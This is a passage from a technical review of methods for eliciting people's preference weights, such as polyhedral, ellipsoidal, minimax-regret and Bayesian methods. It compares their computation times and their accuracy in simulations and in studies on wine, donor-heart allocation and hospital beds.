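| Exact posterior | Multiply by one factor | Integrate over all weights | Integrate again for every question and answer |
| Ellipsoidal method | One-dimensional integrals | None, because the record includes the mean | Mixed-integer program |
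| Expected value of information | Reweight or redraw samples | Average the samples | Search pairs or follow gradients |
| Setwise max-margin | Add constraints | Mixed-integer program | The same kind of program |

### Centres of a feasible set

Recording an answer as an inequality takes almost no computation. To find the analytic centre, Zilberstein and colleagues use Newton's method, which repeatedly fits a quadratic function to the barrier at the current point and moves towards the quadratic's minimum. With m constraints and d attributes, each step takes roughly md² + d³ multiplications, or about 1,200 for six attributes and 20 answers. A modern processor does these in a few microseconds.

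Choosing a question takes longer if it requires further optimisation. *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* (2026) compared four methods for learning a concave utility function of a single quantity, such as money. The two fastest picked their questions at random or by a fixed rule, and the polyhedral method was the slowest.

The centre of gravity guarantees a better cut than the analytic centre but is much harder to compute. Finding it exactly is #P-hard, as is finding the region's exact volume. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. No known algorithm finds the exact centre in time polynomial in the number of attributes.

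This matters less for small problems. One exact method divides the set into simplices, the higher-dimensional equivalents of triangles, and its running time depends on how many corners the set has. The set has at most 506 corners with six attributes and 20 answers, but could have 5 billion with 20 attributes and 40 answers.

For larger problems, a program can estimate the centre of gravity by taking a random walk inside the set and averaging the points it visits. In the flat-hunter's triangle after two answers, 1,000 independent points would give the average weight on commute with a standard error of about 0.004. A random walk needs more points for the same precision because neighbouring points are similar. An approximate estimate is enough, because a cut close to the centre of gravity still removes nearly the guaranteed share of the volume.

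Wei and colleagues' method also depends on the corners, because its ball must contain all of them. Zilberstein and colleagues don't need the corners to bound the diameter. Their box requires only the smallest and largest feasible value of each weight, which takes 12 linear programs for six attributes.

### Regret without a list of options

Computing minimax regret with one linear program for each ordered pair of options takes 9,900 programs for 100 flats. It would take about 4 × 10²¹ for the 62 billion configurations in the car-rental problem of Boutilier and colleagues. That is too many to solve, so the program has to treat the features of the rival option as unknowns too.

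Suppose each feature is present (1) or absent (0), and no weight is above 1. To find the maximum regret of a recommendation x, the program chooses the weights w and the rival y together so as to maximise w·y − w·x. This contains products of two unknowns, wᵢyᵢ, which a linear program cannot handle. But the program can replace each product with a new variable pᵢ and require

pᵢ ≤ wᵢ and pᵢ ≤ yᵢ.

If yᵢ is 0, pᵢ cannot exceed 0. If yᵢ is 1, pᵢ can rise to wᵢ, and the maximisation sets it to that value. In both cases pᵢ equals the product wᵢyᵢ. The result is a mixed-integer linear program.

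Finding the best recommendation requires solving a series of these programs. The computer finds the option with the lowest regret against a small set of rivals, searches for the rival that beats this option by the most, adds that rival to the set, and repeats until no new rival increases the regret. Solvers are often fast in practice, but their running time can grow exponentially with the number of features. *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning* (Defresne, Mandi and Guns, 2025) argues that this running time limits the use of minimax regret in real-time interviews.

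### Sieving millions of options

While iterative sieving is ranking a sample, choosing the next question is just a step in a sorting algorithm. The heavy computation comes after each ranking. For every remaining option x, the program compares it with the top-ranked option y by looking for nonnegative numbers α₁, α₂, … that satisfy

α₁(x₁ − x₂) + α₂(x₂ − x₃) + … ≤ y − x

on every attribute, where x₁, x₂, … are the ranked options from best to worst. If such numbers exist, x cannot be better than y, and the program discards it.

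With 20 ranked options and six attributes, the test for discarding an option is a linear program with 19 unknowns and six constraints. Zilberstein and colleagues report testing millions of options in seconds. Their proof also justifies discarding options that narrowly fail the test, but they skipped this to save time and found that the program removed the same number of options without it.

The method becomes impractical with more attributes because the list grows quickly. At an error of 0.05, each additional attribute makes the list roughly 20 times as long. If the tests took two seconds with six attributes, they would take about 13 minutes with eight and nearly four days with ten.

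### Integrating over a posterior

The exact posterior is easy to write down but hard to average over. A grid with ten values for each of 12 weights has a trillion points.

Monte Carlo sampling avoids the grid, because the error of an average depends on the number of samples and the spread of the posterior, not directly on the number of weights. After each answer, the program can reweight its samples by how well each one predicted that answer. But if the answers are error-free and each question splits the remaining samples about evenly, only about 50 of 50,000 samples remain after ten answers, and the program has to draw new ones. If some answers may be wrong, the program loses samples more slowly, but it still loses them.

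Drawing new samples by Markov chain Monte Carlo takes longer. Sauré and Vielma ran four chains of 6,000 steps each for the simulations in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. This was too slow to run between questions, so they used it only to analyse the answers afterwards.

Choosing questions with the exact posterior would be slower still. With 12 yes-or-no attributes that can be combined freely, there are 265,720 different cuts. Each has two possible answers, so the program would have to compute 531,440 posteriors to find the best question, which would take about six days at one second each.

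The ellipsoidal method uses a normal approximation instead. Moment matching needs only one-dimensional integrals, and a mixed-integer program then selects the question. With 12 attributes, selecting a question on a desktop computer from 2012 took an average of 0.19 seconds when the simulated people answered less accurately and 0.29 seconds when they answered more accurately. Sauré and Vielma set a one-second limit, which the program rarely reached.

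The approximation reduced accuracy only slightly in these simulations. When Sauré and Vielma recalculated the estimates from the same answers by Monte Carlo, the results typically differed by 0.01 on a scale where the average size of a weight is 1. The main obstacle to larger problems is the mixed-integer program, which needs a variable for each product of two yes-or-no features. There are 432 of these variables with 12 attributes and 30,000 with 100.

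The number of feasible sets in a mixture grows even faster. It doubles with every question, because the program keeps each set both with and without the new cut. If finding the centre and longest axis of a set took one millisecond, processing all the sets would take about a minute after 16 questions and 17 minutes after 20. The program therefore keeps only the sets with the most weight.

### Value of information in a large catalogue

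A list of N options contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling the list roughly quadruples the number of pairs to check. A list of 100 options has 4,950 pairs, a list of 1,682 has 1.4 million, and a list of a million has about 500 billion. To compute the expected value of information for each pair, the program also has to search the whole list for the best recommendation after each possible answer, so the total work grows with the cube of N.

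Vendrov and colleagues treat the scores of the two options as continuous numbers that need not match any real product, which avoids checking pairs. Under a logit model, the value of the question changes smoothly with these scores, so the program can repeatedly adjust them in the direction that increases the value fastest, as in training a neural network. In the fastest version, the work in each step depends on the number of attributes and sampled weight vectors, but not on the size of the catalogue.

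This produces two ideal options, which usually don't exist. The program therefore works out which real product it would recommend after each possible answer and asks about those two, because the real products most similar to the ideal options could differ only in some uninformative way. Viappiani and Boutilier's result about recommendations and questions implies that asking about the recommended products instead of the ideal options loses little or nothing.

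The table gives the average time in seconds to choose a question on a 12-core workstation. The greedy method picks one option and then searches the list for its best partner. The gradient times are for the fastest version.

| Catalogue | Sampled weight vectors | Options per question | All pairs | Greedy | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,682 films | 943 | 2 | more than a day | 0.01 | 0.88 |
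| 200,000 books | 100 | 2 | – | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 1 million books | 100 | 2 | – | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 1 million books | 500 | 2 | – | 4.26 | 0.94 |
| 1 million books | 500 | 5 | – | 17.62 | 1.00 |

Gradients save time only in the last two rows. They can also lead to a question that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Vendrov and colleagues start the search from ten different points. The choice of starting points affects the result; with one way of choosing them, the first question about books had a value of 0.076, compared with 0.089 for other methods.

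### Products that a solver has to build

Some products exist only as combinations of parts that must fit together, such as the components of a PC. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, have a solver build the products for each question. For a pair, it chooses two weight vectors, v¹ and v², and two products, x¹ and x², all at once. It looks for a large margin μ that satisfies

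- vⁱ·(Aₖ − Bₖ) ≥ μ − eᵢₖ for both weight vectors and every past answer k
- v¹·(x¹ − x²) ≥ μ
- v²·(x² − x¹) ≥ μ.

As before, the person chose Aₖ over Bₖ in question k. The nonnegative numbers eᵢₖ let a weight vector contradict an answer, so inconsistent answers cannot leave the solver without a solution, but each contradiction lowers the solver's score. The other two conditions require each product to be clearly better than the other under its own weight vector, so the person's choice helps show which vector is closer to the truth. The score is also higher when the products have high utility and when the weights are small, which suits people who care about only a few features.

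Products of unknowns appear here too, and the solver removes them as it does for minimax regret. Teso and colleagues used the method on a PC configuration problem with more than 700,000 valid options, without listing them.

They also found that Bayesian methods quickly became impractical as problems grew, in comparisons with at most 256 products. This was partly because of the settings, since one of the methods was a greedy search that used 50,000 sampled weight vectors. Vendrov and colleagues ran the same kind of search on a million books in under a second, but with only 100 samples.

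Calling a solver for every question becomes slow when the products are hard to construct. Defresne and colleagues measured this on PC configuration and on planning delivery routes where the driver may skip some stops. They compared setwise max-margin with the Choice Perceptron, which calls a solver twice per question, and with their own method, which picks both options from a pool of 10,000 solutions generated beforehand. The table gives the average time in seconds to choose a question.

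| Problem | Setwise max-margin | Choice Perceptron | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC configuration | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.004 |
| Route, 10 stops | – | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Route, 20 stops | – | 52.2 | 0.004 |
| Route, 100 stops | – | more than 300 | 0.050 |

Setwise max-margin has no times for routes because it handles only yes-or-no features. Generating the pool of solutions took less than 20 minutes for the largest problem. These solutions are quick to generate because they may break some of the problem's constraints, but people can still compare them. The program needs a solver only once, to build the final recommendation.

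Defresne and colleagues replace the posterior with 25 weight vectors, each fitted to the answers from a different starting point. The program favours options whose scores have a high average and vary widely across the 25 vectors. Refitting all 25 after each answer is now the slowest step, taking almost a second per question for routes with 20 stops.

### Delays that a person would notice

A person usually takes at least several seconds to compare two options. The program can use that time to prepare the next question for each possible answer, since a comparison query has only two or three. This eliminates a delay of a second or two but only shortens one of 52 seconds.

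Neither cutting-plane nor Bayesian methods have to keep people waiting when there are up to about a dozen attributes and the questions are easy to construct. The same is true for lists of up to about a million options, as long as the program does not check every pair. Long delays are still likely when a solver has to build options for a hard problem, such as routes with 20 or more stops, when sieving involves more than six or seven attributes, or when the program computes an exact posterior for every possible question.

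For combinatorial problems, how the program finds its options can matter more than whether it keeps a feasible set or a posterior. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) says Bayesian approaches to these problems need a lot of computation, but the Choice Perceptron, which is not Bayesian, was too slow for an interview about 20 stops.

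## Simulated comparisons

In a simulation, researchers draw the weights of imaginary people at random, have a program question these people, and measure how far its estimates are from the weights they drew. They can't measure this error for real people, whose true weights they never know. They also decide how often the imaginary people make mistakes and what information about them each method starts with, and these decisions can heavily favour one method.

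### Adaptive questions against fixed questionnaires

Toubia and colleagues tested the polyhedral method on products with four features, each with four levels. Every simulated person answered eight questions according to a logit model. Response accuracy was either high or low, depending on how large people's weights were relative to the random part of their choices. Variation between people was also either high or low. Each of the four combinations had ten groups of 100 people.

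The simulations compared the polyhedral method with three kinds of questionnaire that did not adapt to a person's earlier answers. One used random questions. Another used an orthogonal design, which balances the combinations of levels so that researchers can separate each level's effect. The third used aggregate customisation, which adjusts the questions so that an average person would find the options about equally good.

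The table gives the error in the weights estimated by hierarchical Bayes. An error of 0.5 is half the average size of a weight.

| Questions chosen by | Low accuracy, low variation | Low accuracy, high variation | High accuracy, low variation | High accuracy, high variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.645 | 0.669 | 0.489 | 0.583 |
| Orthogonal design | 0.604 | 0.644 | 0.450 | 0.562 |
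| Aggregate customisation | 0.597 | 0.610 | 0.404 | 0.514 |
| Polyhedral method (2004) | 0.630 | 0.599 | 0.441 | 0.497 |
| Polyhedral, with an error rate | 0.612 | 0.586 | 0.438 | 0.487 |
| Polyhedral, with an error rate and a prior | 0.595 | 0.584 | 0.392 | 0.448 |

The 2004 polyhedral method had a lower error than all three fixed questionnaires when people's preferences varied a lot. When their answers were also accurate, for example, its error was 0.497, against 0.562 for the orthogonal design. When preferences were similar, its error was higher than that of aggregate customisation, and when answers were also inaccurate, it was higher than that of the orthogonal design too (0.630 against 0.604). This is plausible, because one good questionnaire suits everybody if they all want roughly the same thing. If they also make many mistakes, the polyhedral method adapts its later questions to those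 mistakes.

Aggregate customisation had an advantage it would not have in practice, because the researchers supplied the true population averages, which a real pretest can only estimate. They also used these averages to calculate the error rate for the last two methods in the table, and fitted the prior to the distribution from which they drew the people.

That prior accounted for most of the improvement when answers were accurate. Adding an error rate to the 2004 method reduced the error by only 0.003 and 0.010 in the two high-accuracy settings, and adding the prior reduced it by a further 0.046 and 0.039. The test therefore shows how much a correct prior can help, but not how much a prior from a small pretest would.

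How the weights were estimated mattered even more than the choice of questions. In all four settings, random questions followed by hierarchical Bayes gave better estimates than polyhedral questions followed by the analytic centre. With high accuracy and high variation, the errors were 0.583 and 0.680 respectively. Hierarchical Bayes draws on the whole group's answers, and its assumption of normally distributed weights was correct here.

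Much of this gap disappeared when the analytic-centre estimate accounted for errors and the prior. For the questions in the last row of the table, this reduced its error from 0.633 to 0.476 in the same setting, close to the 0.448 of hierarchical Bayes. In the other three settings, the remaining difference was between 0.001 and 0.030. Most of the Bayesian advantage in this test therefore came from information that a polyhedral method can also use.

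### The ellipsoidal method against polyhedral methods

The simulations in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* used products with 12 yes-or-no attributes. In each of four settings, 100 people answered 16 questions, each a choice between two products. The average weight was 0.5 in the low-accuracy settings and 1.5 in the high-accuracy ones. The variance of the weights was half the average weight in the low-variation settings and twice the average in the high-variation ones.

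Sauré and Vielma compared the ellipsoidal method with the 2004 polyhedral method, its 2007 extension with a constant error rate, and the 2013 method that allows for reversed answers. They measured the error in the weights and the hit rate, the share of 100 further choices that each estimate predicted correctly. They also recalculated the estimates from the recorded answers with a full Bayesian model, which separates the quality of the questions from the quality of the estimates. The table gives the hit rate after 16 questions, with the weight error in brackets.

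| Accuracy and variation | Ellipsoidal method | Polyhedral method (2004) | Polyhedral questions, Bayesian estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | 83% (0.67) | 73% (0.99) | 78% (0.80) |
| Low, high | 82% (0.76) | 74% (0.99) | 76% (0.97) |
| High, low | 89% (0.37) | 83% (0.60) | 86% (0.48) |
| High, high | 87% (0.55) | 84% (0.68) | 84% (0.67) |

With low accuracy and high variation between people, the ellipsoidal method led the polyhedral method by eight percentage points, 82 to 74. Better estimation from the polyhedral method's answers closed only two points of that gap, so the other six came from the ellipsoidal method's better questions. When variation was low, better estimation closed half the gap. A prior is more informative about each person when people are similar, so leaving it out of the estimate does more harm.

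Extra questions made some estimates worse. With low accuracy and low variation, the weight error of the 2007 method rose from 0.91 after four questions to 1.00 after 16, while the ellipsoidal method's error fell from 0.84 to 0.67.

The ellipsoidal method predicted market shares less accurately than the 2004 method in all four settings after four, eight and 16 questions. In the setting with low accuracy and high variation, its predicted shares were off by an average of 15 percentage points after four questions, compared with 6 for the 2004 method. After 16 questions, its average error was 5 points, compared with 4 for each of the other methods.

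The estimates, rather than the questions, seem to be responsible for this. When Sauré and Vielma applied the Bayesian model to the answers to the polyhedral method's first four questions, the error in its market shares rose from 6 points to 18. This is probably because Bayesian estimates stay close to the population average when there are few answers, so they make people look too similar. If 60 out of 100 people would buy a product, a program using these estimates might predict that nearly all of them would. Analytic-centre estimates are less accurate for each person, but their errors can partly cancel when the purchases are added up. When every method used Bayesian estimates, the ellipsoidal method's market shares were the most accurate after 16 questions, with an error of 4 points, compared with 6 to 8 for the other methods.

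The design gave the ellipsoidal method an important advantage because the simulated people followed a logit model, which that method assumes and the polyhedral methods do not. Sauré and Vielma also drew the simulated people from the same prior that they supplied to the methods. The polyhedral methods benefited from this too, since all four methods started from an ellipsoid based on that prior.

**A misplaced prior.** Sauré and Vielma repeated the setting with low accuracy and high variation after moving the true population average in a random direction, while the methods still used the old prior. They moved it by the average distance between a person's weights and the population average, about 3.4 here, or twice the length of the original average weight vector. The table gives the error in the weights.

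| Questions and estimate | After 4 questions | After 8 | After 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoidal, own estimate | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Polyhedral (2004), own estimate | 1.17 | 1.01 | 0.83 |
| Ellipsoidal, hierarchical Bayes | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Polyhedral (2004), hierarchical Bayes | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Polyhedral (2007), hierarchical Bayes | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

When each method made its own estimates, the ellipsoidal method kept its lead. When the estimates came from hierarchical Bayes, which can correct the misplaced average, both polyhedral methods led after four and eight questions, and the ellipsoidal method led only after 16. So a researcher with an unreliable prior, a short questionnaire and many respondents might do better with polyhedral questions, although this result covers only one setting and one kind of misplaced prior.

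The errors in the two tables are not directly comparable. The shift made people's weights larger on average, so their answers were more consistent.

### Cutting planes, regret and binary search

Zilberstein and colleagues ran their simulations to choose a method for the heart-transplant study, so they used six attributes, as in the study. For each level of accuracy, they tested every method on the same 20 simulated people with random weights and allowed it at most 250 questions. They measured accuracy as the distance between weight vectors of length 1.

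With error-free answers, the results were as follows.

| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Random questions | Target not reached within 250 |
| Iterative sieving | More than 100 at the stricter accuracy levels |
| Analytic-centre method | Up to about 50 |
| Hybrid of the analytic-centre method and sieving | Fewer than the analytic-centre method, sieving or minimax regret |
| Attribute-by-attribute binary search | About as many as the hybrid |

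The random method updated its feasible set as the analytic-centre method did, so the difference between them comes from how they chose questions. Sieving needed far fewer questions than its theoretical bound, and the analytic-centre method did well although it has no such bound.

Minimax regret was at a disadvantage because it is meant to find a good option on a given list, but here it had to continue until the remaining regret was small enough to guarantee accurate weights.

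The test with errors used a target accuracy of 0.05. Before each choice, the program added a random amount between −δ and δ to the utility of one option, with δ up to 0.1. The analytic-centre and hybrid methods had low errors for small δ and stayed below 0.35 even at the largest δ. Binary search deteriorated the most, and the hybrid's error was 30 percent lower than binary search's. This was a major reason the study used the hybrid, since the two methods needed about the same number of questions when the choices contained no errors.

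An error of 0.35 is still seven times the target. A program that asked no questions and assumed equal weights would typically be off by about 0.65. Large bounded errors can therefore remove much of the accuracy that a cutting-plane method gains by asking questions.

The simulated errors also suited methods with an error margin, because simulated users never chose an option that was worse by more than δ. At δ = 0.1, a utility difference of 0.2 therefore always produced a correct answer. Under the logit model with β = 10, the same difference would produce a wrong answer 12 percent of the time. The test did not include misread questions or other large mistakes.

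Zilberstein and colleagues did not include a Bayesian method, so their conclusion that the hybrid outperforms earlier algorithms applies only to the algorithms they tested. A Bayesian program that modelled the errors would have been a natural comparison, particularly in the second test.

### Direct tests against Bayesian recommenders

Teso and colleagues compared setwise max-margin, which searches for weight vectors that fit the answers by a wide margin, with three Bayesian methods. They measured the utility lost by taking the recommended product instead of the best one. One problem had 27 products and nine weights, and the other had 256 products and 16 weights. They drew 20 simulated people from each of four distributions and allowed up to 100 questions.

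In two of the distributions, people cared about every feature. Max-margin lost about as much utility as the Bayesian methods after the same number of questions, but took much less computing time. In the other two distributions, 80 percent of the weights were zero, and max-margin needed fewer questions to find the best product. Teso and colleagues expected this, because their method penalises large weights and none of the Bayesian methods did anything similar. A Bayesian method could use a prior under which most weights are probably zero, so this result is stronger evidence for making a suitable assumption about people than for max-margin itself.

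The test is also weak evidence about tolerance of mistakes. The simulated people followed a logit model with β = 1, extended to let them call two products equally good. Under this model, a person choosing between two products whose utilities differ by 5 would pick the worse one less than 1 percent of the time. In one distribution the weights ranged from 1 to 100, so most pairs of products would differ by more than 5 and serious mistakes would have been very rare.

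On the much larger PC configuration problem, max-margin needed 50 to 70 questions on average to find a product within 10 percent of the best. Teso and colleagues did not run the Bayesian methods on this problem.

Pourkhajouei, Toffano and colleagues (2023) ran a comparison with more frequent mistakes in *An efficient non-Bayesian approach for interactive preference elicitation under noisy preference models*. They simulated 100 people who chose among 1,000 options and gave a wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however different the options were. They measured accuracy as the share of people for whom the program recommended exactly the best option.

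Their program draws 4,000 weight vectors at random before the first question. After each answer, it counts how many of the person's answers each vector contradicts, and treats a vector as plausible if its count is within two of the lowest. It asks about options that rank first under many plausible vectors. Once the same option ranks first under all plausible vectors, the program recommends it.

This rule rarely keeps a bad weight vector for long. Suppose the true weights are among the 4,000, and another vector predicts the opposite answer on ten of the questions asked. If the person answers 10 percent of questions wrongly, the other vector will mispredict nine of the ten answers on average, while the true weights will mispredict one. The other vector can remain plausible only if the person answers at least four of the ten questions wrongly, which has a probability of about 1.3 percent.

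Minimax regret was inaccurate in this test, as expected of a method that assumes perfect answers. The Bayesian method, which chose questions by approximating the expected value of information, was highly accurate but slow. Pourkhajouei and colleagues found that their own method needed about as many questions as the Bayesian one, was about as accurate or slightly more so, and ran much faster. With five attributes, it took about 0.04 seconds per question. With four attributes, it asked 21 or 22 questions on average, and increasing the list from 200 to 1,000 options made little difference.

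The similar accuracy is less surprising than the name "non-Bayesian" suggests. With a uniform prior and a constant error rate of 10 percent, the posterior probability of a weight vector that contradicts m of K answers is proportional to

0.1^m × 0.9^(K − m).

Each extra contradiction therefore makes a vector nine times less probable. The vectors that the program classifies as implausible have at least three more contradictions than the best one, so they are at most 1/729 as probable. In effect, the program keeps the most probable part of a posterior and ignores differences in probability within it. Unlike a Bayesian program, it doesn't need an estimate of the error rate, although its accuracy falls when errors are more common.

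Part of the difference in speed comes from the settings. The Bayesian method used 50,000 sampled weight vectors, more than 12 times as many as the cutting-plane method. The stopping rules also differed. The Bayesian program stopped when its expected loss fell below 0.001, so it might recommend an option almost as good as the best. That counts as a failure under the accuracy measure, even though the person would hardly notice the difference. With 100 simulated people, an accuracy of 80 percent would have a margin of error of about 8 points, so a small lead could be due to chance.

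Later publications add little independent evidence. Escamocher and colleagues reused most of these test results and added proofs about how often the method finds the best option. *A non-Bayesian preference elicitation approach for noisy decision models*, a thesis from 2025, develops the same idea. Paolo Viappiani co-wrote both the max-margin paper and the 2023 paper, and had earlier helped develop some of the Bayesian methods used for comparison in those papers. His involvement makes it less likely that the Bayesian programs were badly built, but comparisons by other groups would still be valuable.

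### What a fair test would hold equal

Nobody seems to have compared the newest methods of the two families, such as the hybrid method and the ellipsoidal method, on the same simulated people. A fair test would give both methods the same information. If the Bayesian method has a prior, the cutting-plane method could start from a region containing 99 percent of that prior's probability. If the Bayesian method is given the error rate, the cutting-plane method could use it to set how many mistaken answers to allow for. Researchers could then make the prior or the error rate wrong for both methods and see which method's results worsen more.

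Bounded errors match the assumptions of methods that use a feasible set with a margin, and logit errors match those of most Bayesian methods. Some of the simulated people should follow a model that matches neither, for example by favouring the first option or occasionally answering without reading the question.

Both methods would also need the same set of possible questions. Zilberstein and colleagues' method can use hypothetical outcomes with any scores, while Sauré and Vielma's is limited to products with yes-or-no features, which may not allow the best cut.

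Choosing questions and estimating weights should be tested separately, because a method can be good at one and poor at the other. Toubia and colleagues combined each of six ways of choosing questions with each of four ways of estimating weights. The methods should also have the same time per question on the same computer, and researchers should put equal effort into tuning them, because settings can change a result considerably. In *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, which included no Bayesian method, the polyhedral method did much better with one choice of starting points for its utility curve than with another.

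Recording the results after every question would remove the effect of different stopping rules, which a separate comparison could test. The results should include the error in the estimated weights, the utility lost by following the recommendation and the share of choices predicted correctly. They should also include how often the true weights lie outside the feasible set or credible region that each program reports.

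Finally, the test needs enough people to reveal rare failures, because protection against them is the main argument for worst-case methods. If a method fails badly for one person in 50, a simulation with 20 people has a 67 percent chance of missing the problem. It takes 149 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such failure, and many more to estimate how common they are.

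## Studies with people, and whether a weighted sum fits

Real people's true weights are unknown, so researchers check how well an elicitation's results predict further choices. Three studies did this for choices about wine, donor hearts and hospital beds. None of them compared an adaptive cutting-plane method with an adaptive Bayesian one.

### Wine: choosing questions and estimating weights

The largest study, a wine experiment by Toubia and colleagues, was the first to test whether polyhedral choice questions help predict what people choose. Wineries wanted to know whether Americans would accept screw caps on good wine. The researchers recruited 2,255 subscribers to wine newsletters: 1,203 in the United States, 667 in Australia and 385 in New Zealand. The wines differed in closure, type, origin, kind of winery and price, with four levels of each.

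Everyone answered two sets of 12 questions, each offering four wines, with unrelated questions between the sets. The first ten questions in each set were designed by a different method for each set, and the other two were random test questions. Later, each person ranked six cases of wine. One participant in 200 would win a case, normally their first choice, although legal restrictions made the ranking hypothetical in Australia. The researchers then correlated each person's ranking with the ranking predicted by that person's estimated weights. A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no relationship.

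Each person answered questions from two methods, so the researchers could compare the methods on the same people. The table shows the correlations, averaged over four ways of estimating the weights.

| Panel | Polyhedral (2004) | Orthogonal design | Polyhedral, with an error rate | Aggregate customisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.492 | 0.445 | 0.498 | 0.470 |
| New Zealand | 0.429 | 0.405 | 0.457 | 0.411 |
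| United States, first panel | – | – | 0.373 | 0.385 |
| United States, second panel | – | – | 0.282 | 0.270 |

In Australia and New Zealand, polyhedral questions predicted somewhat better than the fixed designs. For the two countries together, the version with an error rate scored 0.034 higher than aggregate customisation (p < 0.02), and the 2004 method scored 0.038 higher than the orthogonal design (p < 0.07). In the United States, the choice of questions made almost no difference. The 2004 method was not tested there, because circumstances outside the researchers' control put every American in the first comparison.

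The way of estimating the weights mattered more. This table averages over the ways of choosing questions.

| Estimate | Australia | New Zealand | US, first panel | US, second panel | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Bayes | 0.512 | 0.421 | 0.408 | 0.337 | 0.411 |
| Analytic centre | 0.453 | 0.426 | 0.365 | 0.243 | 0.350 |
| Analytic centre, with an error rate | 0.465 | 0.420 | 0.353 | 0.279 | 0.366 |
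| Analytic centre, with a population prior | 0.475 | 0.434 | 0.389 | 0.245 | 0.361 |

Hierarchical Bayes was the best estimator overall, with a correlation of 0.41 against 0.35 for the analytic centre. In New Zealand, however, all four estimates did about equally well. Adding an error rate or a population prior to the analytic centre closed at most about a quarter of the overall gap.

These results favour mixing the two approaches. A polyhedral method can choose the questions during the interview, and hierarchical Bayes can estimate the weights once everyone has answered. The mixture suits market research, where a company has many respondents and no one needs an immediate recommendation. It is less useful for a single flat-hunter, unless the program already has answers from earlier users. The study did not test adaptive Bayesian questions, such as those that minimise D-error, so it does not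 show whether polyhedral questions are better than those.

For American buyers, the weights from aggregate customisation implied that screw-capped wines with a $10 discount would win 44.3 percent of the premium market, while the weights from polyhedral questions implied 39.8 percent. Toubia and colleagues note that a gap of this size could decide whether a launch goes ahead.

### Donor hearts: forty questions, and who stayed to answer them

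The heart-transplant study of Zilberstein and colleagues was much smaller but asked more of each person. Participants compared hypothetical results of two allocation policies on six outcomes:

- years of life gained per donor heart
- one-year survival on the waiting list
- the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year
- the transplant rate for patients from disadvantaged communities
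- the transplant rate for patients who are biologically hard to match
- the distance each heart travels.

The screen also showed the rates as deaths and transplants per year. Participants could choose either policy or say that the two were too close to call.

The 26 people who finished answered an average of 39.8 questions, with a range of 17 to 74. Each then answered ten random test questions. The table shows how often the learned weights agreed with these answers. With a tolerance of 0.05, for example, an answer counts as agreement if the chosen policy scores no more than 0.05 below the other one under the learned weights.

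| Tolerance | All answers | Clear preferences only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 80.0% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.7% |
| 0.05 | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 93.6% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks, because many random pairs of policies differ by less than 0.1 in utility. If the test pairs were spread evenly over score vectors of length 1, random guessing would score roughly 70 percent at this tolerance and 50 percent at zero tolerance.

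The second row gives another reason to doubt this study's certificate. The program's error margin was 0.01, but about 18 percent of the clear preferences on the test questions contradicted the learned weights by more than that.

Another 22 people started but did not finish, leaving after 8.3 questions on average. Zilberstein and colleagues removed them from the study, so the results exclude nearly half of the 48 people who began. Their reasons for leaving are unknown. Some may have been short of time, while others may have found the trade-offs confusing or objectionable, and such people might well have different weights from those who finished.

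The finishers were not typical of the public either. The researchers had recruited through academic communities, and 14 of the 26 finishers had doctorates. On average, the finishers gave years of life gained a weight of 0.37. If the 22 who left had given it 0.20 on average, the average for all 48 would have been 0.29. Zilberstein and colleagues used the finishers' average weights to design an allocation policy, and used the same weights to measure utility when they simulated it. The policy achieved 95 percent of the utility possible with perfect foresight, compared with 66 percent for the current US policy.

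Eight answers are too few for the cutting-plane method to certify weights to within 0.05, but a hierarchical Bayesian model could still have used the roughly 180 answers from people who left. With so few answers each, though, their estimates would have stayed close to the population average, which depends mostly on the people who finished. Neither approach can correct for missing people without some information about how they differ from those who finished.

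### Hospital beds: a test of the final recommendation

Johnston and colleagues tested whether robust elicitation leads to a recommendation that people prefer. They recruited 250 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to imagine working in a hospital in May 2020 and to compare policies for giving scarce critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients. The researchers had simulated the outcomes of 25 policies from British data. Each comparison listed the total years of life saved, the overall survival rate, and, for each of six age groups, the chances of survival and of getting a bed.

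Each person answered ten questions chosen by the robust method and ten random ones, with half the participants getting the random questions first. For each set of answers, the program recommended the policy with the highest guaranteed utility. In the final question, the person chose between the two recommendations without knowing which was which. The researchers had worked out the robust questions beforehand for all roughly 30,000 possible sequences of answers, so nobody had to wait.

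The analysis excluded repeat attempts, careless answers and suspiciously fast ones, which left 193 people. Of the 155 who expressed a clear preference in the final question, 94 preferred the robust recommendation and 61 preferred the other, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). For the remaining 38 people, the two recommendations were identical or equally attractive.

This is good evidence that choosing questions carefully helps even in a short interview, since the 21 questions took 6.5 minutes on average. The result also suggests that a worst-case method can allow for errors without becoming too cautious to be useful, as the program allowed for errors adding up to 0.57 over ten questions. But the comparison was with random questions, not a Bayesian method. The test also did not show that the preferred policy was the person's favourite among all 25, which would require a fuller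 ranking from each person. Johnston and colleagues mention an earlier test by Braziunas and Boutilier in which 40 people gave such a ranking for 100 apartments.

### When no weights fit

All three studies used methods that assume a weighted sum describes what people want. Suppose a flat-hunter cares about commute and space but judges every flat by the worse of its two scores. A weighted sum, with weight w on commute and 1 − w on space, cannot express this preference for balance.

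This person prefers a balanced flat with scores (0.4, 0.4) to one with scores (1, 0), which implies that w is at most 0.4. They also prefer it to a flat with scores (0, 1), which implies that w is at least 0.6. If a questionnaire includes both questions, the feasible set is empty, and the researcher at least learns that something is wrong.

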